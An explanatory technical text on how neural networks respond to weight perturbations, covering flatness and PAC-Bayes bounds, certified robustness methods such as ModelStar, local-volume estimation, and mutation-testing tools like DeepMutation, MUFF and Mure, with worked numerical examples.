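Researchers have since defined "flat" in several ways. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, examine three: the volume of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays within a set amount of its value there, the curvature given by the Hessian's trace or largest eigenvalue, and the highest loss within a set distance of the minimum. The average rise in loss under small Gaussian weight noise measures the trace.

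A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") makes the link to new data precise. Choose a reference point $\theta_0$, such as the weights before training, and a noise scale σ, both without looking at the training data. One standard form of the bound holds with 95% confidence over the draw of $n$ training examples:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\text{error on new data}]}_{\text{noised models}}\le\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\text{training error}]}_{\text{noised models}}+\sqrt{\frac{\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)+\ln(40\sqrt n)}{2n}}.$$

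The fraction $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between Gaussian noise around the trained weights and the same noise around the reference point. KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. Increasing σ makes the two distributions overlap more, which shrinks this term, but it also tends to raise the training error of the noised models. Both terms stay low for a network that tolerates a large σ.

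Suppose training on 50,000 examples moved the weights a distance of 20. At σ = 0.2 the square root is 0.22, so the noised models' error on new data exceeds their training error by at most 22 percentage points. This bound rises to 45 points at σ = 0.1 and 447 points at σ = 0.01. The last bound is useless, or "vacuous", because no error rate exceeds 100%.

The bound applies to the noised models, not to the network that will be used. One way to cover that network too is to prove that the noise rarely moves the logits by more than a fraction of the margin, which is the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) takes this approach from earlier work by Neyshabur and colleagues and extends it to networks given adversarial inputs.

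Such bounds have had mixed results in practice. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) cites one success, in which researchers obtained a non-vacuous bound for a noised network by optimising the bound directly. It also cites experiments in which two well-known bounds grew looser as the training set grew. More data usually narrows the gap between training error and error on new data, so those bounds were not tracking that gap.

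### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues also use the rescaling described in the previous section to criticize the idea of flatness. In the two-weight network, multiplying $a$ by 10 and dividing $b$ by 10 leaves the output and therefore the error on new data unchanged, but it changes the response to noise.

| | $a=1,\ b=1$ | $a=10,\ b=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output for a positive input $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |
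| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Average rise in loss, σ = 0.1 on both weights | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Average rise in loss, noise of 10% of each weight | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With a fixed σ, the rescaled copy looks fifty times as fragile as the original. Almost all the damage comes from the noise in $b$, because noise of 0.1 is now as large as $b$ itself.

The same thing happens with whole layers. If $\alpha$ multiplies the weights of one ReLU layer and divides those of the next, the curvatures within the first layer shrink by a factor of $\alpha^2$ and those within the next grow by $\alpha^2$. Dinh and colleagues show that, because $\alpha$ can be any positive number, every minimum with some curvature has an equivalent copy that is as sharp as one likes. Volume also fails as a measure of flatness. Varying $\alpha$ gives an infinite family of equivalent networks, and the low-loss region around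 that family has infinite volume, so all minima are equally flat by this definition.

The PAC-Bayes bound still holds for both copies, but the rescaled copy gets a worse guarantee from the same σ. Dinh and colleagues trace the problem to the step from KL divergence to flatness. Applying the same change of coordinates to two distributions preserves the KL divergence between them but alters the curvature. They acknowledge that, in experiments, the minima found by ordinary training tended to be flatter when they generalised well, but they argue that flatness, defined this way, can't be the explanation.

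The natural reply is to measure noise against the weights, as in the last row of the table. For noise proportional to each weight, with relative scale ρ, the average rise is

$$\frac{\rho^2}{2}\sum_i w_i^2H_{ii},$$

and rescaling has no effect on it, because the squared weights grow exactly as the curvatures shrink. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same cancellation and multiplies a layer's curvature by the squared length of its weights. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) develops a related measure and proves that rescalings of a ReLU network leave it unchanged. The layer-normalised noise of Peng and colleagues, described in the previous section, has the same advantage in experiments.

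Even a sharpness measure that is unaffected by rescaling may not predict generalisation. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang et al., 2020) compared more than 40 candidate predictors of generalisation on over 10,000 trained convolutional networks, and found that measures of sharpness under weight perturbation were among the best. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko et al., 2023) studied mostly transformers, the design behind current language models, and found little correlation with generalisation even when the measures were unaffected by rescaling. Sharpness correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases sharper models did better on data unlike the training set. A gentle degradation curve is therefore weak evidence that a language model will perform well on new data.

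### Random directions and the worst direction

A random perturbation is a poor way to look for the most damaging one. Consider perturbations of a fixed length $r$, small enough for the slope to decide what happens. The loss rises most when the perturbation points along the gradient $g$, and the rise is then $r\lVert g\rVert$. A random direction in a space with very many dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient. It changes the loss by about $r\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt d$ (the root-mean-square value), and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Dividing one by the other,

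$$\frac{\text{worst case}}{\text{typical random case}}=\sqrt d.$$

In a network with 7 billion weights, noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.005 per weight has a length of about 418. To first order, it typically changes the loss as much as a perturbation of length 0.005 along the gradient, which is about 84,000 times shorter.

Trying more seeds barely helps, because the most damaging of a million random draws is typically only about five times as bad as an ordinary one. It is still about 17,000 times less damaging than the worst-case perturbation of the same size.

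At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is 0, so the effect of a small perturbation depends on the curvature. The worst direction raises the loss more than a random direction does on average, by a factor equal to the largest curvature divided by the mean curvature. This ratio is 2 in the two-weight network, and it could be as high as $d$ if a single direction had all the curvature.

These ratios hold only for small steps, since the gradient changes as the weights move. An attacker who wants to move the weights further has to recompute it. Tsai and colleagues do this with an attack adapted from methods for making adversarial examples. It computes the gradient, moves every weight a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any weight that is now more than a set amount from its original value. It repeats this up to 200 times. An ordinarily trained digit classifier with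 layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons was fragile under this attack. Targeted bit flips also do more damage than random ones.

A model that survives 500 random seeds has therefore passed a reasonable test for undirected damage. The result says almost nothing about deliberate tampering.

### Proving that no small change matters

An alternative to searching for the worst perturbation is to try to prove that no weight change within a stated limit alters the network's answer to a given input. Such a proof is called a certificate. The limit is usually a maximum change, ε, to each weight.

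Tsai and colleagues derive their bound by following an error forward through the layers, which the small network from the first section can illustrate. On the input (0, 1), label 1 scores 5 and label 2 scores 3, a margin of 2. In this example, each weight in $W_1$ can change by up to ε.

1. The absolute values of the inputs add up to 1, so each sum in the first hidden layer moves by at most ε. ReLU never enlarges a change.
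2. The absolute weights entering a neuron of the second hidden layer add up to at most 14, so no activation there moves by more than 14ε.
3. The output weights for the two labels differ by 2, 1 and 1, which makes 4 in total. The lead therefore changes by at most 4 × 14ε = 56ε.

Label 1 stays ahead as long as 56ε < 2, or ε < 0.036. The network is small enough to work out the true limits exactly, and the next table compares them with the certified limits for each layer.

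| Perturbed layer | Certified limit on ε | True limit on ε |
|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | 0.036 | 0.167 |
| $W_2$ | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| $W_3$ | 0.091 | 0.091 |

The bound is exact for the last layer and nearly five times too strict for the first. It assumes at every step that each error does as much harm as possible, even when the errors can't all do so together or occur in neurons that stay switched off. For a deep network, the bound multiplies one such factor per layer, and Tsai and colleagues conclude that it can cover only small perturbations.

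Random noise is less disruptive than either column indicates. Gaussian noise with σ = 1/3 on all nine weights of $W_2$ flips the label in only about 3% of draws, although a deliberately chosen change of just over 1/3 per weight flips it.

In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020), Weng and colleagues bound the network's output between two linear functions of the weights and use these bounds to find the largest weight perturbation certified to leave the answer correct. They connect this limit to quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits, because rounding changes each weight by at most a known amount. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) bounds the effect of changing the input and the weights at once.

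A bound can also serve as a training target. Tsai and colleagues add two penalties to the usual loss, one for the worst-case error in the margin and one for large weight norms. They summarise accuracy under attack as the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size, and this area was about twice as large for their best network as for the ordinary one. Training against the gradient attack instead did not work well.

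### ModelStar

The most detailed certificates so far come from Zubair, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ModelStar*, who keep track of the whole set of outputs that a perturbed network could produce. They describe the set by a centre and a list of directions:

$$\{\,c+\alpha_1v_1+\dots+\alpha_mv_m\,\},\qquad \text{with linear limits on the }\alpha\text{'s}.$$

At the perturbed layer, the centre $c$ is the layer's normal output. Each $\alpha_j$ is the change to one weight, and $v_j$ is the effect of a unit change in that weight on the layer's output. In the small network, the input (0, 1) gives the sums (3, −2, 8) at the second hidden layer. The weight 9 multiplies an activation of 1, so its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the set is a line of points (3, −2, 8 + α).

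The description is exact up to this point. Later linear layers multiply the centre and the directions by their own weights. ReLU bends the set, so ModelStar replaces the bent shape with a slightly larger one with straight edges, which requires solving many small optimisation problems. At the end, the program checks whether the set touches the region where a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. The certificate holds if there is no overlap. Otherwise the answer is unknown, because the overlap may lie in the part that the enlargement added.

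Perturbing two layers is harder because the unknown changes in one layer multiply those in the other. The set is then no longer linear, so ModelStar has to enlarge it again.

Zubair and colleagues state perturbations as a percentage of a layer's weight range, the difference between its largest and smallest weight. In a layer with weights from −0.1 to 0.1, a perturbation of 0.03% lets each weight move by 0.00006. They perturbed all the weights of one layer at a time, with these results among others:

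| Network | Perturbed layer | Perturbation | Images certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 5 hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 neurons | First, 802,816 weights | 0.03% | 189 of 200 |
| Digit classifier, 5 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers | First, 72 weights | 0.5% | 20 of 20 |
| The same | Fifth, 73,728 weights | About 0.03% | 20 of 20 |
| VGG19, an image classifier with 19 layers | First fully connected, 103 million weights | 0.01% | 15 of 20 |

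The method of Weng and colleagues certified 52 of 200 images on the first of these tests and 8 of 20 on the last. Zubair and colleagues used a reimplementation of that method because they could not find the original code in its repository. The gap between ModelStar and the older method was widest when two layers were perturbed. For some perturbations of the third and fourth layers of the fully connected digit classifier, ModelStar certified all 200 images and the older method certified none.

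They also applied ModelStar to an aircraft collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and to a network that predicts how long aircraft parts will last. They certified safety properties of these networks, such as that the predicted lifetime falls when a sensor reading worsens.

Zubair and colleagues needed an average of two hours per image to certify VGG19 against a 1% perturbation of its first fully connected layer. They left out the convolutional layers because certifying those would have taken too much memory and time.

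The published experiments cover the rounding error of 8-bit storage for only some layers. VeriVITAL's *Weight Perturbation Verification (ModelStar)*, a guide from the developers of the software that contains the method, gives the maximum such error as 0.195% and treats the experiments as covering errors of this kind. For the first layer of the fully connected digit classifier, however, the tests stop at 0.05%, about a quarter of that maximum.

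A small certified limit doesn't establish that a layer is fragile, because the limit also depends on how loose the certificate is. In the fully connected digit classifier, the earliest layers received the smallest limits. This may be partly because they are more fragile. Zubair and colleagues cite experiments by Cheney and colleagues (2017), who put Gaussian noise on one layer at a time and found networks more sensitive in their lower layers. But a perturbation in an early layer also passes through more ReLU steps, each of which loosens the certificate. Among the convolutional layers of the other digit classifier, the limits instead fell from 0.5% for the first layer to about 0.03% for the fifth. Zubair and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the coarser description of the set that they used for the later layers to save computing resources.

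Each certificate covers one input and, in most of these tests, one layer. The noise experiments on language models perturb billions of weights across all layers and measure behaviour over many prompts. No certificate described here comes near that scale, so sampling is the practical option, even though it can miss the worst case.

### Measuring the volume around a model

Researchers can also use random directions to estimate how much of weight space behaves like a given model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call this the local volume. They draw a boundary around the trained weights where the outputs have changed by a set amount, usually a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the original output probabilities. The local volume is the probability that a random initialisation of the network would fall inside that boundary.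 Unlike ordinary volume, this probability is finite even when some weights have no effect.

The basic procedure moves the weights in a random direction and uses a binary search to find the distance $r$ at which the outputs have changed by the set amount. It repeats this for, say, 100 directions. In $n$ dimensions, a region's ordinary volume is proportional to the average of $r^n$ over all directions. The version with initialisation probabilities works in much the same way.

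The power $n$ causes the trouble. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid that reaches a distance of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. A random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones stop it early, at about 1.41. A ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid would have a radius of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.16. With 4,810 weights, the size of the smallest network that Scherlis and Belrose tested, the estimate is too small by a factor of

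$$\left(\frac{3.16}{1.41}\right)^{4810}\approx10^{1690}.$$

The procedure is unbiased in principle, but nearly all of the average comes from a few rare directions that run far along the long axes, and no realistic number of draws will include them.

This distance of 1.41 gives the same information as the average rise under Gaussian noise, because for a quadratic change in behaviour both depend on the mean curvature, and therefore on the trace. The volume instead depends on the product of the axes, which is hard to estimate from a few random draws.

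Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. They find the flat directions using the records of each weight's squared gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps. They can tell which version of the method is better without knowing the true volume, because an unbiased estimate of a positive quantity has at most a $1/k$ chance of exceeding the truth by a factor of $k$. A larger estimate is therefore almost certainly a better one. They were surprised that, on the smallest network, using the full Hessian to choose directions hardly helped, while using only its diagonal helped a great deal.

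For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate the probability at 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, though they acknowledge that the accuracy of this estimate is unclear. The effect of changing the cutoff is more informative for noise tests. The estimated volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power $n/2$, as it would if the change in behaviour grew with the square of the distance. In an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, this pattern held for cutoffs from 0.00001 to 0.01 nats. The second-order approximation at the start of this section therefore seems to describe small random perturbations of real networks reasonably well.

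Scherlis and Belrose also tested the old link between flatness and generalisation. They trained a second copy of the image classifier with an extra term that rewarded bad performance on a held-out set of "poison" images. This copy fitted its training data but did worse on new images, and it ended with a smaller local volume than the normal copy. Its volume had been larger for much of training, but the order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the poison images and on ordinary validation images diverged sharply. The comparison involves one kind of network and a deliberately poisoned copy, so it supports the link but doesn't show how well volume would rank ordinary models. EleutherAI, the research group where both worked, later found local volume a poor detector of misaligned models and set the line of research aside.

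## Mutation testing of trained networks

Mutation testing uses weight changes to judge a set of test inputs, rather than to learn about the network as the experiments and proofs described so far do. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced *DeepMutation*, which they believed was the first mutation testing framework designed for deep learning. Researchers still use its operators.

### Eight ways to damage a network

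Ma and colleagues defined eight operators that alter a trained network without retraining it.

| Operator | What it does |
|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | Replaces a weight with a random draw from a Gaussian distribution centred on it |
| Weight shuffling | Picks a neuron and shuffles the weights on its incoming connections |
| Neuron effect blocking | Sets a neuron's outgoing weights to 0 |
| Neuron activation inverse | Reverses the sign of a neuron's sum before the activation function |
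| Neuron switch | Swaps the roles of two neurons in the same layer |
| Layer deactivation | Removes the effect of a whole layer |
| Layer addition | Inserts a layer, such as a copy of an existing one |
| Activation function removal | Removes the activation function, such as ReLU, from a whole layer |

They also defined eight operators that change the training data or the training program, for example by mislabelling some examples, before a new network is trained. Such operators later became the main alternative to weight mutation.

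To make a mutant at the level of weights or neurons, the program copies the network and applies one operator to a random 1% of its weights or neurons. Gaussian fuzzing here therefore changes only 1% of the weights, unlike the weight noise described earlier, which changes all of them. Ma and colleagues made 50 mutants with each of the first five operators and up to 50 with each of the layer operators.

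The program then drops every test input that the original network labels wrongly, because a mutant's mistake on that input would reveal nothing new. Next, it runs each mutant on the remaining inputs and discards any mutant that gets more than 20% of them wrong. Almost any test would expose such a mutant, so it can't help distinguish good tests from poor ones.

### Kills and the mutation score

In ordinary mutation testing, one failing test is enough to kill a mutant. Ma and colleagues found this rule too generous for networks, because a large test set nearly always contains at least one image that a mutant gets wrong. They count classes instead. An input kills class $c$ of a mutant if the original network correctly assigns the input to $c$ and the mutant doesn't. With $M$ as the set of mutants, $C$ as the set of classes and $K(m)$ as the classes killed in mutant $m$,

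$$\text{mutation score}=\frac{\sum_{m\in M}|K(m)|}{|M|\times|C|}.$$

The small network from the first section can serve as an example. Suppose it labels four test inputs correctly, and a tester makes three mutants:

- Mutant 1 comes from Gaussian fuzzing, which happens to lower the weight 9 in $W_2$ to 8.
- Mutant 2 inverts the first neuron of the second hidden layer. On the input (0, 1), the neuron's sum changes from 3 to −3, so ReLU makes its output 0.
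- Mutant 3 blocks the middle neuron of the first hidden layer by setting its outgoing weights, −7, 6 and 4, to 0.

The table gives the logits for labels 1 and 2.

| Input | Correct label | Original | Mutant 1 | Mutant 2 | Mutant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 5 and 3 | 4 and 3 | 8 and 0 | 5 and 3 |
| (0.05, 1) | 1 | 4 and 3.35 | 3.05 and 3.35, kill | 7.35 and 0 | 4 and 3.35 |
| (0.1, 1) | 2 | 3 and 3.7 | 2.1 and 3.7 | 6.7 and 0, kill | 3 and 3.7 |
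| (1, 0) | 2 | −8 and 20 | −8 and 20 | 0 and 12 | −8 and 20 |

The inputs kill class 1 in mutant 1, class 2 in mutant 2 and nothing in mutant 3, so the score is

$$\frac{1+1+0}{3\times2}=\frac13.$$

(The example ignores the 20% limit, since one mistake in four already exceeds it.)

Now suppose the tester had only the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). Neither kills a mutant, so the score falls to 0, even though the network and its mutants haven't changed and the network's accuracy is 100% on both test sets. The mutation score therefore measures the quality of the test set, not the model. The two inputs that made the difference are close to the decision boundary, where the network switches from one label to the other. With the second input at 1, it switches when the first reaches about 0.074. Ma and colleagues think their score mainly measures how close the inputs are to this boundary.

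One third is the highest score any test set could reach here. Lowering the 9 can only turn label 1 into label 2, inverting the neuron can only turn label 2 into label 1, and the blocked neuron never fired, so blocking it changes nothing. The formula still divides by all six combinations of mutant and class. In a large network nobody knows the highest attainable score, so it is safer to compare the scores of two test sets on the same mutants than to interpret one score on its own.

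### The original experiments

Ma and colleagues tried the method on three image classifiers, which were small even for 2018. Two classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the third sorts the photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Ma and colleagues report a separate score of at most 10% for each class of test image, and the scores below are the sums over the ten classes.

| Network | Trainable weights | Test accuracy | Mutation score of the test set |
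|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 107,786 | 97.0% | 85% |
| Larger network, digits | 694,402 | 98.7% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 network | 1,147,978 | 78.3% | 90% |

The least accurate network has the test set with the highest mutation score. The two digit classifiers share a test set, apart from the few images that each one gets wrong, but the set's score is 85% with one and 56% with the other. A mutation score therefore depends on the mutants as well as the tests, and a score of 85% means little unless the network and the mutation operators are known.

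To check that the score tracks quality, Ma and colleagues compared samples of equal size, one drawn evenly from all ten classes and the other with about 80% of its images from a single class. The even sample scored higher for every network, but this is weak evidence because a formula that counts killed classes tends to favour a sample with more images of most classes. They also report the average error rate, the share of test images a mutant gets wrong, averaged over mutants. This measure doesn't count classes, and it was also higher for the even sample, but by less than half a percentage point on the digit test images (4.38% against 4.06%, and 1.55% against 1.47%). The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 (11.48% against 9.00%).

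The average error rate understates the damage a 1% mutation does, because the filter has already removed the most damaged mutants, those with more than 20% errors. Measuring brittleness with these operators requires keeping those mutants.

### Judging inputs with the same mutants

In the worked example, each column of the table gives the results for one mutant and each row those for one input. No mutant changes the label of (0, 1) or (1, 0), while one in three changes the label of each input near the boundary. Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, call the share of mutants that change an input's label the label change rate, and use it to detect adversarial examples. This is plausible because many attacks alter an image only until it crosses the decision boundary. That leaves the image just past the boundary, where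 a slight shift in the boundary is enough to change its label again.

Wang and colleagues found that adversarial images did have much higher label change rates than ordinary ones. Their detector runs an image through one mutant after another and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose ordinary images change label on 1% of mutants and adversarial ones on 10%. If 50 mutants in a row leave the label alone, that result is

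$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.90}\right)^{50}\approx117$$

times as likely for an ordinary image as for an adversarial one. In their best configuration, they detected over 90% of adversarial images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with fewer than 100 mutants per image on average.

Ordinary images near the boundary also have high rates, as (0.05, 1) does in the example, so a detector will raise false alarms on some of them. An attacker who knows about the detector could push an image further past the boundary, but the change would be more visible. Unlike the mutation score, the method doesn't require the correct label. Ghanbari and colleagues list several later uses of mutants, including deciding which test data to examine first and estimating a model's accuracy.

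### Mutants that are too easy or impossible to kill

The mutation score is useful only if the mutants are hard but not impossible to kill, and many are too easy. Ghanbari and Tavakkol (2025), in *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing*, applied the five weight and neuron operators of Ma and colleagues to ten networks. When one wrong label counted as a kill, the test sets for all eight image classifiers killed every mutant, more than 24,000 in total, and so would all get a perfect score. Counting killed classes, as Ma and colleagues do, gives a finer scale but doesn't make the mutants harder to kill.

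The two text classifiers in the same study had the opposite problem. For the network that rates film reviews, 246 of 515 mutants survived, and for the one that sorts news stories, 462 of 605 did. The counts don't show how many of these survivors are equivalent mutants.

Some operators produce equivalent mutants because of how they are defined. DeepMutation++, the successor to DeepMutation, can remove a layer only if the layer's input and output have the same shape. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) found in *MUFF* that only dropout layers met this condition. A dropout layer switches off random neurons during training and does nothing afterwards, so removing it from a trained network doesn't change the network's predictions.

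### Results that depend on the random draw

Kim and colleagues also measured how much randomness affects a mutant's accuracy. They used the activation inverse operator of DeepMutation++ to make two mutants of the same digit classifier, with the same settings but different random choices of neurons. The mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points. When they mutated two classifiers trained separately with the same code, the difference was 63 points.

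They then used each operator to make 20 mutated copies of a network and counted the training inputs on which some copies were right and others wrong. The table shows this disagreement rate for four networks, which read digits, recognise speakers, estimate where an eye is looking, and steer a simulated car.

| Operator | Digits | Speakers | Eye gaze | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | 0.3% | 8.6% | 70.5% | 33.2% |
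| Neuron effect blocking | 33.1% | 70.2% | 91.9% | 30.7% |
| Weight shuffling | 67.1% | 81.2% | 98.0% | 74.6% |
| Neuron switch | 79.3% | 45.3% | 94.9% | 42.1% |
| Neuron activation inverse | 99.97% | 100% | 98.3% | 46.3% |

The measure is harsh because an input counts if even one of the 20 copies deviates, but the rows still differ widely. On the digit classifier, randomly changing the sizes of the weights barely affected the answers, while inverting randomly chosen neurons produced very different mutants from one draw to the next. A network can be robust to one kind of damage but not another, and a single mutant may not represent its operator or its network well.

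Jahangirova and Tonella (2020), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, proposed a statistical definition of killing a mutant. A tester trains the original network several times, makes several copies of the mutant, and compares the accuracies of the two groups on the test set. The tests kill the mutant only if the difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

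Training a second batch of copies can reverse even this verdict, as Tambon and colleagues point out in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2023). They propose estimating the probability that a mutant is killed.

### Do weight mutants resemble real faults?

Mutation testing of ordinary programs depends on the assumption that tests that catch small artificial mistakes will also catch real ones. A programmer might well type > instead of ≥, but a developer would not shuffle the incoming weights of one neuron in a finished network by a comparable mistake. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and say they designed their operators to measure the quality of test data, not to simulate human faults.

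Panichella and Liem (2021) take the objection further in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* They compare the training algorithm to a programmer who rewrites a program until it passes its tests, and the training data to those tests. This makes it unclear which part a mutation should alter. They also argue that the usual assumptions, that programmers write nearly correct code and that tests for simple faults catch complex ones, don't apply to trained networks without further argument.

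DeepCrime (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) mutates the training code or data instead of the weights. Its operators are based on faults that developers have made, such as training for the wrong number of epochs, choosing an unsuitable loss function or losing part of the training data. It trains the network 20 times with the fault in place, and the 20 resulting networks together count as one mutant.

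DeepCrime also scores each operator by how severe a fault must be before the tests detect it. Kim and colleagues give an example with noise in the training data. Suppose the training set, which serves as the most demanding test available, kills the mutants once noise affects at least 30% of the data, while the test set kills them only from 50% upwards. The test set then catches the faults in half of the full range, out of the 70% that were detectable, and scores

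$$\frac{1.0-0.5}{1.0-0.3}\approx0.71.$$

The denominator leaves out faults too slight for even the training set to detect, so likely equivalent mutants no longer depress the score.

This realism makes mutants slow to generate. On Kim and colleagues' hardware, DeepCrime took an average of 20,545 seconds (5.7 hours) to generate a mutant, while DeepMutation++ took 23 seconds.

The realism objection weakens the claim that a high mutation score predicts success at finding developers' mistakes. It matters little for Wang and colleagues' detector, which works as long as the mutants shift the decision boundary. They can evaluate the detector directly by counting the adversarial images it catches.

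### MUFF

Kim and colleagues tried to keep weight mutation fast while fixing its instability and its excess of easy mutants. They suspected that the existing operators were too crude. A neuron is either blocked or not, and inverting one is a drastic change. Gaussian fuzzing is gentler, but DeepMutation++ multiplies each selected weight by a random factor, and a negative factor changes the weight's sign. The program also forces every mutated weight into the range from −1 to 1. In the small network from the first section, this would reduce a selected weight of 9 to at most 1, even if the tester asked for very little noise.

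MUFF has two operators that only shrink weights:

$$w'=w\,(1-\lambda),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

The weight inhibitor shrinks a random sample of the network's weights, 5% by default. The neuron inhibitor shrinks the outgoing weights of selected neurons. At λ = 1 the selected weights become 0, which resembles blocking. Smaller values of λ cause milder damage, which the tester can adjust continuously.

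A binary search then looks for the mildest damage that the training set can still detect:

1. The program sets λ to the middle of its range and mutates 20 separately trained copies of the network.
2. It checks whether the average accuracy is stable, and adds 20 more mutated copies at a time, up to 100, until it is.
3. If the training set kills the mutant, or the mutant never becomes stable, the program tries a lower λ. If the mutant survives, it tries a higher one.
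4. It repeats these steps until the remaining range of λ is narrower than 0.0005.

The program labels a mutant stable when the standard error of its mean accuracy is below 5% of that mean. Suppose a mutant's copies average 50% accuracy with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 20 copies, the standard error is $20/\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5 points, which is 8.9% of the mean. With 80 copies, it is 2.2 points, or 4.5% of the mean, so the program labels the mutant stable.

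MUFF's operators usually reached stability with the minimum of 20 copies, and needed 29 on average in the worst case. On the steering network, by contrast, the five weight and neuron operators of DeepMutation++ needed averages of 84 to 105, even though Kim and colleagues gave them the same binary search. (They counted a failure to stabilise as 120.)

To see whether the mutants distinguish good tests from poor ones, Kim and colleagues compared a full test set with a weakened one, from which they had removed the inputs that the network found difficult. Sensitivity is the share of the score that disappears:

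$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{score of full set}-\text{score of weakened set}}{\text{score of full set}}.$$

In the example of noisy training data, a weakened test set that killed only the mutants with at least 90% noise would score 0.14, compared with 0.71 for the original set, giving a sensitivity of 80%. If both sets had the same score, the sensitivity would be 0 and the mutants would be useless for comparing them.

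| Average sensitivity | Digits | Speakers | Eye gaze | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMutation++ | 20% | 7% | 1% | 40% |
| DeepCrime | 85% | 47% | 26% | 50% |
| MUFF | 100% | 92% | 29% | 89% |

DeepMutation++ had a low average on digits, even though one of its operators, Gaussian fuzzing, reached 97%. None of the other four weight and neuron operators exceeded 1.2%. Fine control over the size of the change seems to matter more than the choice of tool.

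MUFF's lead may come partly from the scoring rule. Kim and colleagues assign a sensitivity of 100% whenever the search finds usable mutants with the full test set but none with the weakened one. This can happen because the weakened set kills no mutants, which is what the measure is meant to capture, or because every candidate is unstable. In preliminary runs on the gaze and steering networks, instability caused the perfect scores.

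The objection about realism still applies to MUFF. Kim and colleagues compared the distributions of neuron activations in different mutants and found that MUFF's mutants resembled one another much more than they resembled DeepCrime's, and concluded that MUFF's mutants form a separate class. Mutants built from real faults thus behave differently inside the network from mutants with shrunken weights, and success at detecting one kind does not guarantee success at detecting the other. MUFF was 61 times faster than DeepCrime, averaging 339 seconds per mutant, but took about 15 times as long as DeepMutation++.

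### Making it cheaper

Even when mutants are quick to generate, running them is slow. In the study by Ghanbari and Tavakkol, one dog-breed classifier had about 6,000 mutants and 8,580 test images, so running every mutant on every image would take about 52 million runs of the network. Three tools from 2025 and 2026 reduce this work.

In *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, Lyons and Ghanbari (2025) tested DeepMaacc, which offers two ways to speed up mutation testing, on eight small image classifiers. The first groups neurons with similar weights and mutates each group as a unit, which yields fewer mutants. But damaging several neurons at once does more harm than damaging one, and the mutation scores were 27% too high on average. The second mutates neurons one at a time, groups mutants whose altered neurons have similar positions and weights,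 and tests one random member of each group. Its average error was only 2%, but Lyons and Ghanbari note that overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, so the error for a particular network and setting could be larger.

Ghanbari and Tavakkol's tool, DM#, groups mutants by their behavior rather than by the location of the change. It runs every mutant on a small sample, usually one input per class, and applies a Fourier transform to each list of outputs, which expresses the list as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It then groups mutants with similar wave strengths and tests one mutant from each group on the full test set. Grouping by the raw outputs instead raised the error 24-fold. The reason isn't obvious, since a Fourier transform by itself preserves the distances between lists up to a constant factor. The gain seems to come either from that factor or from keeping only the waves'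 strengths and ignoring their positions.

Ghanbari and Tavakkol also tried a cruder method that saved more time, running all the mutants on only the inputs near the decision boundary. This cut the time by 67% but raised the average error in the score to 11%.

Mure, a tool that Ghanbari and colleagues published in 2026, avoids recomputing the layers before a mutant's first altered layer. If the first altered layer is the sixth, the first five compute exactly what they do in the original network, so Mure runs the original once, stores the fifth layer's activations, and starts each such mutant from them. All three mutants in the worked example keep the first hidden layer's activations unchanged, so on the input (0, 1) they could all start from the stored values 1, 0 and 1. Ghanbari and colleagues prove that the results are identical to those of full runs, as long as the unaltered layers are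 deterministic and the mutation operators don't add or delete layers.

| Method | Average time saved | Average error in the mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMaacc, grouping neurons | 70% | 27% too high |
| DeepMaacc, grouping mutants | 35% | 2%, after errors in both directions cancel |
| DM# | 28% | 0.7% |
| Mure | 45% | None |

The rows come from different sets of networks, so small differences between rows mean little. When Ghanbari and colleagues ran DM# on their own 15 networks, it saved 64% of the time, more than twice the figure in the table.

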